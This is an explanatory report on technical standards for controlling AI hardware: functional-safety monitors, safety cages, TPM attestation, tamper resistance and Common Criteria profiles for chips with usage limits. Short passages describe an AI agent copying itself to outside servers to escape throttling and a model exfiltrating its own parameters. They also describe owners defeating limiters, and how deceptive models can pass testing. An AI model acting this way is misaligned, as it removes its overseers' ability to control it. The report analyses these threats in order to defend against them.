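The definitions touch on resistance to control. A controller has to be authorised, which excludes a thief with a stolen key. The document lists lost communication, limited resources, "system defection" and "security" among the reasons for an out-of-control state. It doesn't define "defection", which could describe an AI system that turns against its controller but is more likely a mistranslation of "defect". "Security" could cover an owner tampering with a chip. No heading in the table of contents mentions tampering, attacks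 or authentication, although the sections on risk management and safety-critical design might cover them.

Without such rules, a dishonest owner could falsely appear to meet the requirement that a system show its state. If the owner's software produces the status report, it can display "throttled" while the chips run at full speed. A power meter would show that the report was false, as long as the owner couldn't tamper with the meter too.

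An AI agent running on the cluster could also resist control by copying itself to another company's servers when it detected that its allowance was low. The cluster would then throttle on time and pass every test of its control points, even though the agent was still running outside the authority's span of control. Because a licence check restricts only what the chips compute, a standard would need to require limits on what leaves the cluster, which flexHEG's interlock could enforce.

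### What its status as a Technical Specification means

TS 8200 is a Technical Specification, so it needed approval only from SC 42's participating members and reflects a narrower agreement than an International Standard would. ISO/IEC began preliminary work in August 2021 and published it in April 2024, after an eight-week ballot on the final draft. DIN's catalogue lists it as a "pre-standard", and a rival specification could define control points differently.

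No revision of TS 8200 appears to be planned. In July 2026, ISO/IEC's catalogue entry still showed the first edition and no project to replace it. Related work has moved on to human oversight. A work list from India's standards body, BIS, includes an SC 42 project, number 42105, to write guidance on it. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on the same subject, appeared in July. TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, so both projects could use its vocabulary.

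A committee working on constrained chips could also adopt the definitions in TS 8200 without waiting for a new edition. Many of TS 8200's own terms come from other standards. Its definition of functional safety, for example, is from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

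## ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440: safety functions around an AI system

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when it is needed. For example, a fast press that stops when a hand breaks a light beam is safe only if the beam, the wiring and the brake all work. IEC 61508 grades how reliably such protection has to work. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report from 2024, applies functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part Technical Specification in preparation, is meant to turn the report's contents into requirements. Both documents cover the use of a simple device outside an AI system to override it, which IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 allow but do not address.

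### How often the protection may fail

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels and two ways of measuring them. A "demand" is an occasion when the protective function has to act. If demands arise no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability that the function fails on a demand. If they arise more often or continuously, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
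|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm next to a workbench, and about once in ten years it swings the arm towards the person working there. Dangerous demands then arise 0.1 times a year. The factory's risk assessment tolerates 0.00005 injuries a year, which would mean one a year among 20,000 such robots. The protective function may therefore fail on at most

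0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005 of demands, or 1 in 2,000,

which is level 3. The level applies to the protective function, but it depends on how the network behaves. If the network swung the arm at someone once a year, the protection could fail only 1 time in 20,000, which is level 4.

Engineers often reach such figures by duplicating parts. Suppose the motor current runs through two relays, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails to open 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both relays fail 1 time in 10,000, which is five times better than required. But perhaps 5% of failures have a shared cause, such as a hot cabinet that welds both sets of contacts. Shared causes alone make both relays fail on 1 demand in 2,000, and the total is about 1 in 1,700. The design just misses its target, and the engineers might replace one relay with a different type or test both more often.

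These calculations cover random hardware failures. A design mistake is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and only changing the design removes it. IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes mainly through rules on how people specify, build and test the system, and the rules get stricter at higher levels.

### Where the AI sits

SC 42 published TR 5469 on 8 January 2024, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards has since adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. When it was published, mature functional safety standards gave little guidance on any of these uses, and some forbade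 AI.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, but additional methods can cover the rest. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. One product can contain several classes, since the code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

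The classification also depends on what the AI does. The robot arm could involve AI at every level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network recognises a hand and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports that a brake is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program chooses the stopping distances |
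| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A program suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The network that moves the arm changes how often the protection has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | The same network, with protection that works however it behaves |

When TR 5469 was published, no known methods reduced the risk from Class III technology far enough for any level from A1 to C. At Level D, existing standards are enough, whatever the class. The AI may also keep learning while in use, which the table in TR 5469 excludes at the other levels. Level D is the most useful idea in the document for hardware constraints, because it means a committee can certify a limit around a frontier model without understanding the model, as long as the model cannot affect the limit.

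The robot's network is at Level C as long as the factory's calculation relies on a rate of one dangerous swing in ten years. To move it to Level D, so that safety no longer depends on trusting the network, the engineers have to assume that dangerous swings may come at any time. Any dangerous failure of the protection would then soon injure someone, so the protection may fail no more often than the tolerable injury rate of 0.00005 a year, or about 6 × 10^-9 an hour. That requires integrity level 4, one level higher than at Level C.

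Level D also requires separation. TR 5469 gives a sandbox and a hypervisor as examples, and both are usually software that isolates one program from another. They may be enough for a network that only computes arm movements. An AI agent that writes and runs code could find a flaw in them, so a separate circuit is a safer way to provide the separation.

Petrie's embedded off-switch contains no AI, so a model on the chip could count as Level D if the security blocks are properly separate from it. A model under a flexHEG guarantee processor that only counts operations could also count as Level D. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a language model to review logs. If that model can stop the chip, it is AI inside the protective function, at Level A1 and probably in Class III.

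The clause on AI hardware in TR 5469 is a single paragraph on hardware faults. A fault in a chip can corrupt its memory, its sensor readings or the order in which a program runs, so an AI system needs reliable hardware as much as any other system. The clause refers to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for lists of faults. A later clause cites evidence that random bit errors rarely do much harm to deep neural networks, and suggests deliberately altering individual weights to find the vulnerable parts. TR 5469 discusses limits on an AI system under architecture, and does not specify whether a circuit or a program should enforce them.

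### A monitor that overrides the network

The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes three arrangements for containing an AI component that goes wrong, and designers can combine them. In the first, several networks do the same task and vote, preferably after different teams have trained them on different data. In the second, a detector switches to a back-up when it finds a problem, and the back-up may be an ordinary controller or "power off". In the third, a supervision function confines the system to a safe range.

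A detector can check a network's inputs, its internal state or its output. An input check looks for data unlike the training data, but an attacker can fool a network with image changes too small for people to notice. An internal check might use the network's own confidence, but networks are often confidently wrong. An output check compares the output with a known boundary, so it works even if nobody knows why the network made a mistake.

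The supervision function builds on the output check. TR 5469 also calls this arrangement a safety cage. On the robot arm, the cage could be a vertical plane between the arm and the person, which the arm must never cross. A small circuit monitors the arm through its own sensors and controls the motor power:

1. The network commands a movement.
2. The monitor reads the arm's distance from the plane and its speed towards it.
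3. It calculates how much room the arm would need to stop if the network applied full power until the brakes took hold.
4. If the arm has more room than that, the monitor lets the command through unchanged.
5. Otherwise it cuts the power and spring-loaded brakes close. They stay closed until someone resets the robot by hand.

Suppose that the monitor and brakes take *t* = 0.02 seconds to respond, full power accelerates the arm by *a* = 10 metres per second squared, and the brakes slow it by *b* = 10 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v*, the arm needs

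*v t* + ½ *a t*² + (*v* + *a t*)² ÷ 2*b*

metres. At its top speed of 2 metres a second, this is 0.040 + 0.002 + 0.242 = 0.284 metres, or about 28 centimetres. At half a metre a second it is less than 4 centimetres.

A monitor that acted only when the arm reached the plane would act too late, because the arm would travel another 28 centimetres. One that always acted when the arm was 28 centimetres from the plane would be safe but would keep the arm out of a strip where it could work slowly. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can constrain an AI system so tightly that it behaves like the limiter, which leaves no point in using AI.

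The formula avoids both problems. It is a simple case of what control engineers call a barrier function. The brakes can keep the arm behind the plane from any combination of distance and speed that the formula allows, whatever the network does next. TR 5469 notes that such safe sets are typically conservative, as this one is, because the network will rarely apply full power at the worst moment.

TR 5469 is also cautious about having a person do the monitor's job. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because they don't understand why it is driving so carefully.

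### Why the monitor can be certified and the network can't

Engineers check ordinary safety software against a written specification. A learned model has training data instead, so there may be no rule to check a particular movement against. Examples added to remove one hazard can change how the model handles another, so engineers can't test each fix separately. Tests based on the structure of the program also work badly, because the structure of a network doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem. A model that passed its tests can also perform worse when someone installs a new sensor or changes the lighting.

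The monitor's specification is the formula. If each of its two sensors can give 1,024 different readings, there are about a million combinations, and a test bench that checks 1,000 a second can test them all in under 18 minutes. The network's input may be images from a camera pointed at the workbench. Even for a small greyscale camera of 640 by 480 pixels, the number of possible pictures has about 740,000 digits, which is far too many to test.

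Once the logic is right, a laboratory can calculate the monitor's failure probability from its few parts, as in the relay example, but it can only estimate the network's error rate from samples. TR 5469 points out that sampling gives a confidence interval with no hard upper limit, and that the interval holds only if conditions in use are similar enough to those in the test.

The certificate would still depend on the assumptions in the formula. If wear halved the braking force, the arm would need 53 centimetres to stop from full speed, and it would cross the plane by about 24 centimetres. A standard would therefore have to require regular brake tests. The certificate would also cover only the hazard the engineers had described. For example, the monitor wouldn't react if the arm threw a screwdriver across the plane.

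### TS 22440: from report to requirements

A Technical Report can't make recommendations, so TR 5469 sometimes describes good practice as though everyone already followed it ("Additional scrutiny is done"). Before the report was published, Simkin (2021) described the work in slides as due "to continue as TS".

The specification started as a single project, which ISO/IEC deleted on 6 May 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry *ISO/IEC WD TS 22440*. ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as new projects the same day, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-2*. Part 3 is further along in the public record, where ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists it as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

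| Part | What it will contain | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Requirements | Requirements on risk factors, processes, methods and architectures | Project registered, May 2024 |
| 2, Guidance | Guidance on the same subjects | Project registered, May 2024 |
| 3, Examples of application | Worked examples | Committee draft, comments closed April 2026 |

The entries for Parts 1 and 2 are probably out of date, since examples would not normally circulate long before the requirements they illustrate. If the 36-month limit for ISO/IEC projects runs from registration, the parts registered in May 2024 have until May 2027, or May 2028 with an extension.

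All three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469. Part 1 matters most for hardware constraints because its scope includes requirements for using a non-AI safety function to keep an AI system safe. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the document as one to use with the applicable functional safety standards, so the maker of a monitor would presumably still calculate its integrity level under IEC 61508. The non-AI safety function could also be a conventional program on a separate small computer instead of dedicated hardware, and IEC 61508 has long covered programmable devices.

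According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, AI experts from SC 42 and functional safety experts from the IEC subcommittee SC 65A are writing the series in a joint working group. BSI assigned the proposal to its AI committee, while DIN lists the project under the German committee for functional safety.

*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a mailing-list post, gives an engineer's view of the gap. Kindermann heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and wrote the post the week the TS 22440 group was due to meet in Sydney. He thinks that if he had to defend using AI in a safety system today, people would ask why he took the risk, but that one day he might have to explain why he didn't use it. He complains that people put some data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and he wants them to manage their requirements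 and produce solid proof that the concept works.

BSI's proposal also included a sentence that offered "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, but no tests. DIN's summary omits that sentence, perhaps only because the summary is shorter.

### A language model has no stopping distance

The robot's monitor works because engineers can measure how close the arm is to danger and know a safe state for it, which is standing still with the brakes on. A language model often has no such measure or safe state. Nobody can measure how far a helpful answer about chemistry is from a dangerous one, and the same answer may be harmless when given to a teacher but useful to a poisoner. Cutting the power may not make the situation safe, because someone may have already read the model's message.

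Stopping an AI system may also do damage. If an AI agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database, a monitor could halt it after it has deleted the old copy but before it has finished the new one. The agent's designers could prevent this by making it keep the old copy until the new one is complete, but they would need a similar safeguard for every task that is unsafe to interrupt, and a general-purpose agent may take on tasks they never considered.

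TR 5469 states that technical supervision is sometimes not feasible, for example when decisions are highly complex or when a system has learned new behaviours. It also uses the IEC 61508 definition of harm, which covers physical injury and damage to property, the environment or people's health. Deception or loss of privacy counts as harm only if it leads to one of these, so many ethical constraints fall outside functional safety even where engineers could build them.

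Better measurements of AI agents would help with part of the calculation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent's rate of unsafe actions, and how reliably people can interrupt it, could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis. If every unsafe action calls for an override, the rate of unsafe actions is a demand rate. An agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day and does something unsafe in 1 of 10,000 would need an override every ten days on average, 365 times as often as the robot arm. But the measured rate holds only for tasks like those in the test, and it could rise sharply if someone deliberately provoked the agent.

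Attackers also make failure rates a poor measure of how well a limit on AI chips will hold. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and the limiter on each is at the weak end of level 3, with 10^-7 dangerous failures an hour. One limiter will fail about every four days. Each failure frees one chip until someone replaces the limiter, which hardly matters if the limit is meant for large training runs. But an owner who finds a design flaw in the limiter, which the failure rate would not reveal, might free all 100,000 chips in an afternoon.

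IEC 61508's rules on systematic failures help, since careful design leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to find. But a flaw that normal operation would trigger once in a century may count as tolerable, even though an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every day. TR 5469 discusses ways to trick AI models but leaves the control of malicious action out of its scope. It also suggests that developers can sometimes omit protection if attackers could harm only themselves. With AI chips, however, an owner who removes the limit puts other people at risk. A standard for constrained chips would also need evaluation against attackers, which security standards cover.

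### Limits on power, networks and machines

Defenders of the monitor-and-override approach can reply that the monitor doesn't have to understand the model, because engineers can still measure how much power a cluster draws, how much data leaves it and how the machines connected to it move. The reply is convincing for machines such as the robot arm, whose monitor works the same way whether the arm's commands come from a small network or a large language model.

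The network connection is a harder case. A developer might want to stop anyone, including the model itself, from copying a model whose parameters take up a terabyte. A circuit on the only outgoing cable could limit traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, so sending out the parameters would take about 116 days. This monitor has one quantity to measure, a written rule and an obvious safe state (a disconnected cable). A laboratory could test it and calculate its integrity level much as it would for the robot. But the limit would not stop short harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a poison, which might take up 10 kilobytes and get out in a tenth of a second.

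The limit would also restrict legitimate use, as the crude monitor did on the robot arm. If each conversation needs 200 bytes a second, the cable can carry 500 conversations at once, far too few for a large AI company. The company could raise the limit a thousandfold to serve 500,000 conversations, but copying the parameters would then take less than three hours. It might do better to keep a strict limit on the machines where it trains and tests new models, and serve customers from other machines. The copy of the model on the machines that serve customers would then need some other protection.

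Power limits need similar planning, because hospital systems or other critical services may depend on the cluster. An operator can run those services elsewhere, and a standard could require the operator to do so before relying on the power switch as a safety function.

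## The security standards: trusted chips, evaluated devices and threats to AI

Four ISO/IEC security standards are relevant to AI chips. ISO/IEC 11889 specifies a chip that records which software a computer has started. ISO/IEC 19790 grades the tamper resistance of devices that hold secret keys, and ISO/IEC 15408 sets out how a laboratory evaluates a product's resistance to attack. ISO/IEC 27090, the newest, covers attacks on AI systems.

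### A chip that keeps a record

ISO/IEC 11889 specifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip found in most PCs. In its announcement of the standard's first edition, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that designed the TPM, described it as an inexpensive component that stores keys and passwords and checks a PC's software for changes at start-up (Trusted Computing Group, 2009).

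The Slovak edition of the standard, *STN ISO/IEC 11889-1* (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2021), describes a TPM as a passive component that accepts commands and returns responses, so it inspects nothing by itself. It needs hardware protection because it provides three roots of trust, for storage, measurement and reporting. A root of trust is a component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly, because nothing underneath can check it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya et al., 2022), a NIST report written with engineers from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Cisco, argues that hardware is a stronger foundation than software or firmware, which attackers can modify fairly easily. It adds that a hardware root is a smaller target if it contains little code.

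Measured start-up extends trust from the root to the rest of the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a computer that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory loads the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage measures the next before starting it. The measurement is a hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single bit of the code. The kernel doesn't measure itself because a malicious kernel could report the fingerprint of a good one.

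The TPM keeps these measurements in a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only "extend" the register, an operation that ISO/IEC (2015) lists in the module's cryptography subsystem:

new = hash(old || measurement)

The two bars mean the numbers are joined end to end. Real registers commonly hold 256 bits, but a toy version works the same way. Its register holds two digits and starts at 00, each measurement has three digits, and the hash is the remainder after division by 97.

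1. The bootloader's measurement is 512. Joined to the old value it makes 00512, and dividing by 97 leaves 27.
2. The kernel's measurement is 380. Joined to the old value it makes 27380, and dividing by 97 leaves 26.

The final value of 26 depends on both measurements and on their order. If someone had altered the bootloader so that its measurement was 513, the register would have gone to 28 and then to 56. If the same two programs had loaded in the opposite order, it would have ended at 78.

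A malicious bootloader might try to hide its presence by adding a measurement that brings the register back to 26. This is easy in the toy version, because 28059 also leaves a remainder of 26, but with a sound 256-bit hash the search would take around 2^256 attempts. If the hash is weak, an attacker who can write two programs with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one approved and then run the other. The older edition of the standard depended on SHA-1, which has this weakness, and ISO/IEC (2009) lists a "SHA-1 Engine" among the module's components.

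### Asking a distant machine what it has started

A regulator in another country can use the register only if the machine can convincingly report the register's value. Remote attestation does this with a signed statement about the code and settings a device is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, published an architecture for remote attestation by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334. The document is informational and defines no message formats, but the roles it describes apply to almost any attestation scheme.

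Suppose that a licensing authority will renew an AI chip's allowance only if the chip is running version 7 of an approved metering program:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who plays it here |
|---|---|
| Attester | The AI chip, including its root of trust |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the chip's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The publisher of version 7, which supplies the expected register value |
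| Verifier | A laboratory that examines the chip's reports |
| Relying party | The licensing authority, which acts on the laboratory's result |

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The laboratory sends the chip a nonce (a single-use random number).
2. The root of trust signs the register value together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The laboratory checks the signature against the public key that the chip maker has vouched for.
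4. It checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
5. It compares the register value with the expected value for version 7.
6. It signs a result, and the licensing authority decides whether to renew the allowance.

Without the nonce, an owner could save a good report, replace the metering program and send the old report again. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the laboratory asked for it, but the measurement in it may still be out of date. The chip may have taken the measurement at start-up months earlier, and the software could change a moment after the chip signs. The authority has to decide how stale a report it will accept.

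The laboratory must also store every nonce until the chip replies. For a million chips, it could instead send an epoch identifier, a value that many devices share until the next one replaces it. An owner could then reuse a report within the same epoch, which would be tolerable for an hourly status check but not for Petrie's licences, which must each work only once.

Rival governments would care about who sees a chip's raw report, which may reveal weaknesses such as outdated firmware. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the chip obtains a signed result from a verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the chip gives its raw report to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts. Two governments could then each use their own laboratory, but more people would see the raw report. The passport model also gives a standards committee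 less to agree on, since only the results need a common format.

Under RFC 9334, a server with several accelerators is a composite device. Each accelerator signs its own report, and a lead attester collects these reports and adds one about how the parts fit together. A rule about the size of a training cluster would depend heavily on the lead attester's own report.

### What a valid report leaves open

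A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip had loaded particular code, but not that the code behaves well. If version 7 mistakenly counted operations on 4-bit numbers as zero, every chip would still pass attestation, and a developer that trained in 4-bit arithmetic would never use up its allowance.

If the chip also measures a model's parameters, the resulting hash identifies the model, so a regulator can tell whether a company is serving the version that a laboratory tested for deception. Without this check, a company could submit one model for testing and sell another. But if the test missed the deception, the deceptive model's hash will still match that of the tested version.

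An attacker can also exploit a bug in the metering program while it runs, after it has been measured, and the register will not change unless something measures the program again. Attestation also covers only the machines that report, so an owner with 1,000 registered chips and 500 secret ones can send 1,000 valid reports. Petrie's embedded off-switch avoids this second problem because its chips are off by default.

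A TPM records a forbidden program but doesn't stop it from running, so attestation constrains a device only when something else acts on the result. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to act on it. A manufacturer can keep an AI model encrypted and release the key only to a device that passes attestation. Alternatively, a protected watchdog timer can force a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh results about the device's health. The watchdog is meant to recover computers from malware that blocks updates, but a similar circuit could throttle an accelerator.

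### How the TPM became an ISO/IEC standard

The TPM came from outside ISO/IEC's committees. According to the foreword of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2009), TCG prepared the text and JTC 1 adopted it under "the PAS procedure". In this procedure, an organisation that JTC 1 has recognised as a submitter submits a finished specification, and the national bodies vote on making it a full International Standard. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, but ISO and IEC also use that name for a separate type of document that is easier to approve and has a limited life.

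The procedure appeals to industry groups because they submit a finished text. OASIS, another consortium, told members preparing a submission on security advisories that the ballot would go to JTC 1 as a whole, not to the security experts in SC 27, so it wanted to show SC 27 a draft beforehand. But OASIS would "not in any case accept substantive technical changes", since its own members had already approved the work.

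The national bodies' objections in the 2009 ballot do not appear to be public. The record is much better for TPM 2.0, the successor that TCG submitted a few years later. Germany's comments, DIN's *Template for comments and secretariat observations* (October 2014), run to 11 pages, and most entries propose "Withdrawal of the proposed document."

Some of the objections were procedural. JTC 1 had not held the review ballot due within five years of the 2009 edition. Another objection was that TPM 2.0 was so different and so much more complex that a fast-track vote left no time for proper consultation. DIN complained that TCG had not worked cooperatively or transparently with SC 27, and wanted JTC 1 to question TCG's status as a submitter.

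Other objections concerned how little the draft guaranteed. A manufacturer could leave out any command not marked as mandatory and still conform. The draft recommended RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits but set no minimum, and it still permitted SHA-1. DIN also objected that the draft had made an anonymous form of attestation optional, so a buyer could no longer count on every TPM having it.

The most serious objection was about who controls the module. A 2012 German government paper had called for complete control by device owners, freedom of choice, and modules that are switched off at delivery. The 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 11889 has a component called "Opt-In". Under the new draft, according to DIN, a TPM would already be on when the buyer unpacked the computer, and the buyer could never switch it off completely. Some of its key hierarchies would be outside the owner's control, and firmware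 could overrule the owner in others. DIN feared that German government systems might end up "under alien control". It also doubted whether the design was compatible with a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems that a German court had recognised in 2008.

The draft passed, and Trusted Computing Group (2015) named 23 countries that voted for it, including the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Germany is not on the list, and TCG did not report negative votes or abstentions. Under the quarter rule, 23 approvals outweigh seven reasoned objections, so Germany would have needed at least seven allies to stop the draft. Germany may have won a small concession, because ISO and IEC kept the old edition available through 2025. According to ISO/IEC (2009), this gave users time to tailor the new edition to "their security and privacy objectives".

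Germany's position would be a problem for any standard on constrained AI chips. It wanted the owner alone to control the module, but a hardware limit on the owner works only if the owner lacks that control. DIN accepted that TPM 2.0 suited "appliances", devices that someone other than the owner controls, but worried about general-purpose computers. A standard limited to accelerators in very large data centres might therefore avoid the objection, though DIN's list of threatened machines included servers as well as laptops.

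ISO/IEC registered a draft of a new edition of Part 1 on 21 July 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), and DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists it as the intended replacement for the 2015 text. Both catalogues assign it directly to JTC 1, not to SC 27, so TCG has probably used the PAS route again. TCG has also added two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to its own specification, according to *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026). If a chip had the licensing authority's public key wired into its circuits, a signature scheme that a quantum computer could break would be a serious problem, because nobody could replace the key.

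### Four levels of tamper resistance

An attestation key is worthless if the owner can read it out of the chip. ISO/IEC 19790 specifies security requirements for cryptographic modules, the devices or components that hold keys and compute with them, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, tells laboratories how to test them. The US government's rules for such modules, FIPS 140-3, refer to ISO/IEC 19790, so a maker that wants to sell encryption equipment to federal agencies has a strong reason to follow it. The standard has four levels, and physical protection increases with each:

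| Level | Physical protection, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show whether someone has opened the module |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; the module erases its keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any side and erases the keys at once, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

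A tamper-evident flexHEG enclosure corresponds roughly to Level 2, and one that enforces promises about future use to something like Level 4.

Erasing the keys stops a payment terminal from processing payments, but an accelerator without keys can still multiply matrices, so its owner might trigger the alarm deliberately and keep computing. The flexHEG enclosure therefore has to disable the chip itself. A designer could also make the accelerator depend on a key, for example by encrypting everything in its memory. Erasing the key would then stop the work in progress, but the chip would stay unusable only if the owner couldn't load a new key.

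A certificate under ISO/IEC 19790 also covers only what is inside the module's boundary. The maker of a guarantee processor could have it certified at Level 4 and then connect it to the accelerator with ordinary wires, which the owner could cut. Putting the accelerator inside the boundary would solve this, but the protective envelope would then have to release the accelerator's heat while still preventing drilling.

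### A security profile for a chip with a usage limit

ISO/IEC 15408, better known as the Common Criteria, is more flexible because it doesn't specify in advance what a device should do. The people who need a type of product can write a protection profile, which states what the product must protect, against whom, and how thoroughly a laboratory must examine it. A manufacturer then writes a security target, which explains how its product meets the profile, and the laboratory evaluates the product against the security target. In 2014 DIN asked for a protection profile for the TPM.

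The standard has five parts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025), which ordered updated drafts of all five. Part 2 is a catalogue of security functions and Part 3 a catalogue of assurance measures, so the authors of a profile mostly choose from existing components. For an accelerator with a usage limit, the core of the profile could look like this:

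| Asset | Threat | Security objective |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining allowance | The owner loads an old licence again | The chip accepts each licence only once |
| Metering program | The owner reinstalls a version with a known flaw | The chip refuses versions older than the current one |
| Signature check | The owner disturbs the power supply at the moment of the check | The chip detects abnormal voltage and halts |
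| Link to the computing units | The owner cuts the meter off | The computing units stop when they lose contact with the meter |
| Attestation key | The owner opens the chip and reads the key | The key never leaves the chip, and opening the chip destroys it |

Each objective would then be translated into requirements from Part 2, which has components for detecting replays, resisting physical attack and staying in a secure state after a failure. The stated assumptions would include one that the licensing authority keeps its signing key safe, since no test of the chip can show whether it does.

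A laboratory could evaluate both firmware licensing and Petrie's embedded off-switch under this profile, because it leaves the design to the manufacturer. Rules that change after installation are harder to accommodate. A certificate covers a particular version of a product, and an evaluation can take many months, so a laboratory cannot repeat it whenever a group of governments signs a new rule for flexHEG. The profile could instead cover the mechanism that accepts signed rules and treat the rules themselves as data. The certificate would then show that a chip obeys only properly signed rules, regardless of whether those rules are wise.

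Finally, the profile needs an assurance level. The seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory examines the device, not how much the device does. At EAL4, evaluators study the design and some of the source code or circuit description, and try to break in. At EAL7, the developer must supply formal mathematical arguments about the design. Profiles often take one level and strengthen a single component, and an EAL4 profile strengthened this way is labeled "EAL4+". For a usage limit, the component to strengthen is the vulnerability analysis.

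### When the owner is the attacker

Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by adding up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the device, and equipment. Suppose an attack on the limiter needs several kinds of expert (8 points), takes up to two months (7), relies on restricted design documents (3) and uses specialised equipment (4). That makes 22 points before counting access. If the attackers are outsiders who can reach the chip only with difficulty, access adds 10 points, for a total of 32. If the attacker is the owner, who has unlimited access, it adds none and the total stays at 22.

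The strictest vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5, requires a device to withstand every attack rated at 24 points or less. The same limiter would therefore pass if the profile covered only attacks by outsiders and fail if it also covered attacks by the owner. It would pass an unmodified EAL4 evaluation in both cases, because EAL4 only requires resistance to attacks rated at 13 points or less. A profile for constrained chips should probably require EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, though even that doesn't cover a state with its own chip laboratory, whose attacks could score well above 24.

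The assumptions have to change too. Profiles for servers and network equipment commonly assume that the device is in a locked room and that its administrators are trustworthy. Here, the attacker owns the room and employs the administrators. Birkholz and colleagues write that physical possession enables attacks on attestation, so a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own. They add that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract its attestation key.

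Evaluators have dealt with hostile owners before. Banks issue smart cards knowing that some cardholders will attack the cards. The digital tachograph, which records a lorry driver's hours, is an even closer parallel. The haulier who owns it may profit from a false record, and EU law requires it to have a security certificate. Some hauliers responded by holding a magnet near the motion sensor on the gearbox so that a moving lorry appeared to be parked. This falsified the data reaching the certified recorder without tampering with the recorder itself, and the owner of an AI chip might do the same with a power meter.

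How hard an attack is to repeat may matter more than how hard it is to find. If the first attack takes two months but leads to a method that a technician can apply in ten minutes, one technician working eight hours a day could unlock 48 chips a day, or 10,000 in about seven months. If every chip needs a week in a laboratory, one laboratory would take 192 years to unlock the same number. Smart-card evaluators already rate finding an attack and repeating it separately, and a profile for AI chips could set a minimum rating for each.

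### Roots of trust inside accelerators

A TPM sits beside a computer's main processor and has no direct access to what an accelerator loads. Chip makers have begun to put roots of trust into accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Caliptra is an open-source block of circuitry that a company can build into a processor or an accelerator. It gives the chip an identity, measures the firmware at start-up and signs reports about it.

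Because Caliptra's design is public, auditors could compare it with scans of finished chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guarantee processor. Caliptra does not limit anything, but a committee could adopt it, or something like it, as the reporting part of a constrained chip. The committee would then need to specify only the meter, the licence format and what the chip does when its allowance runs out.

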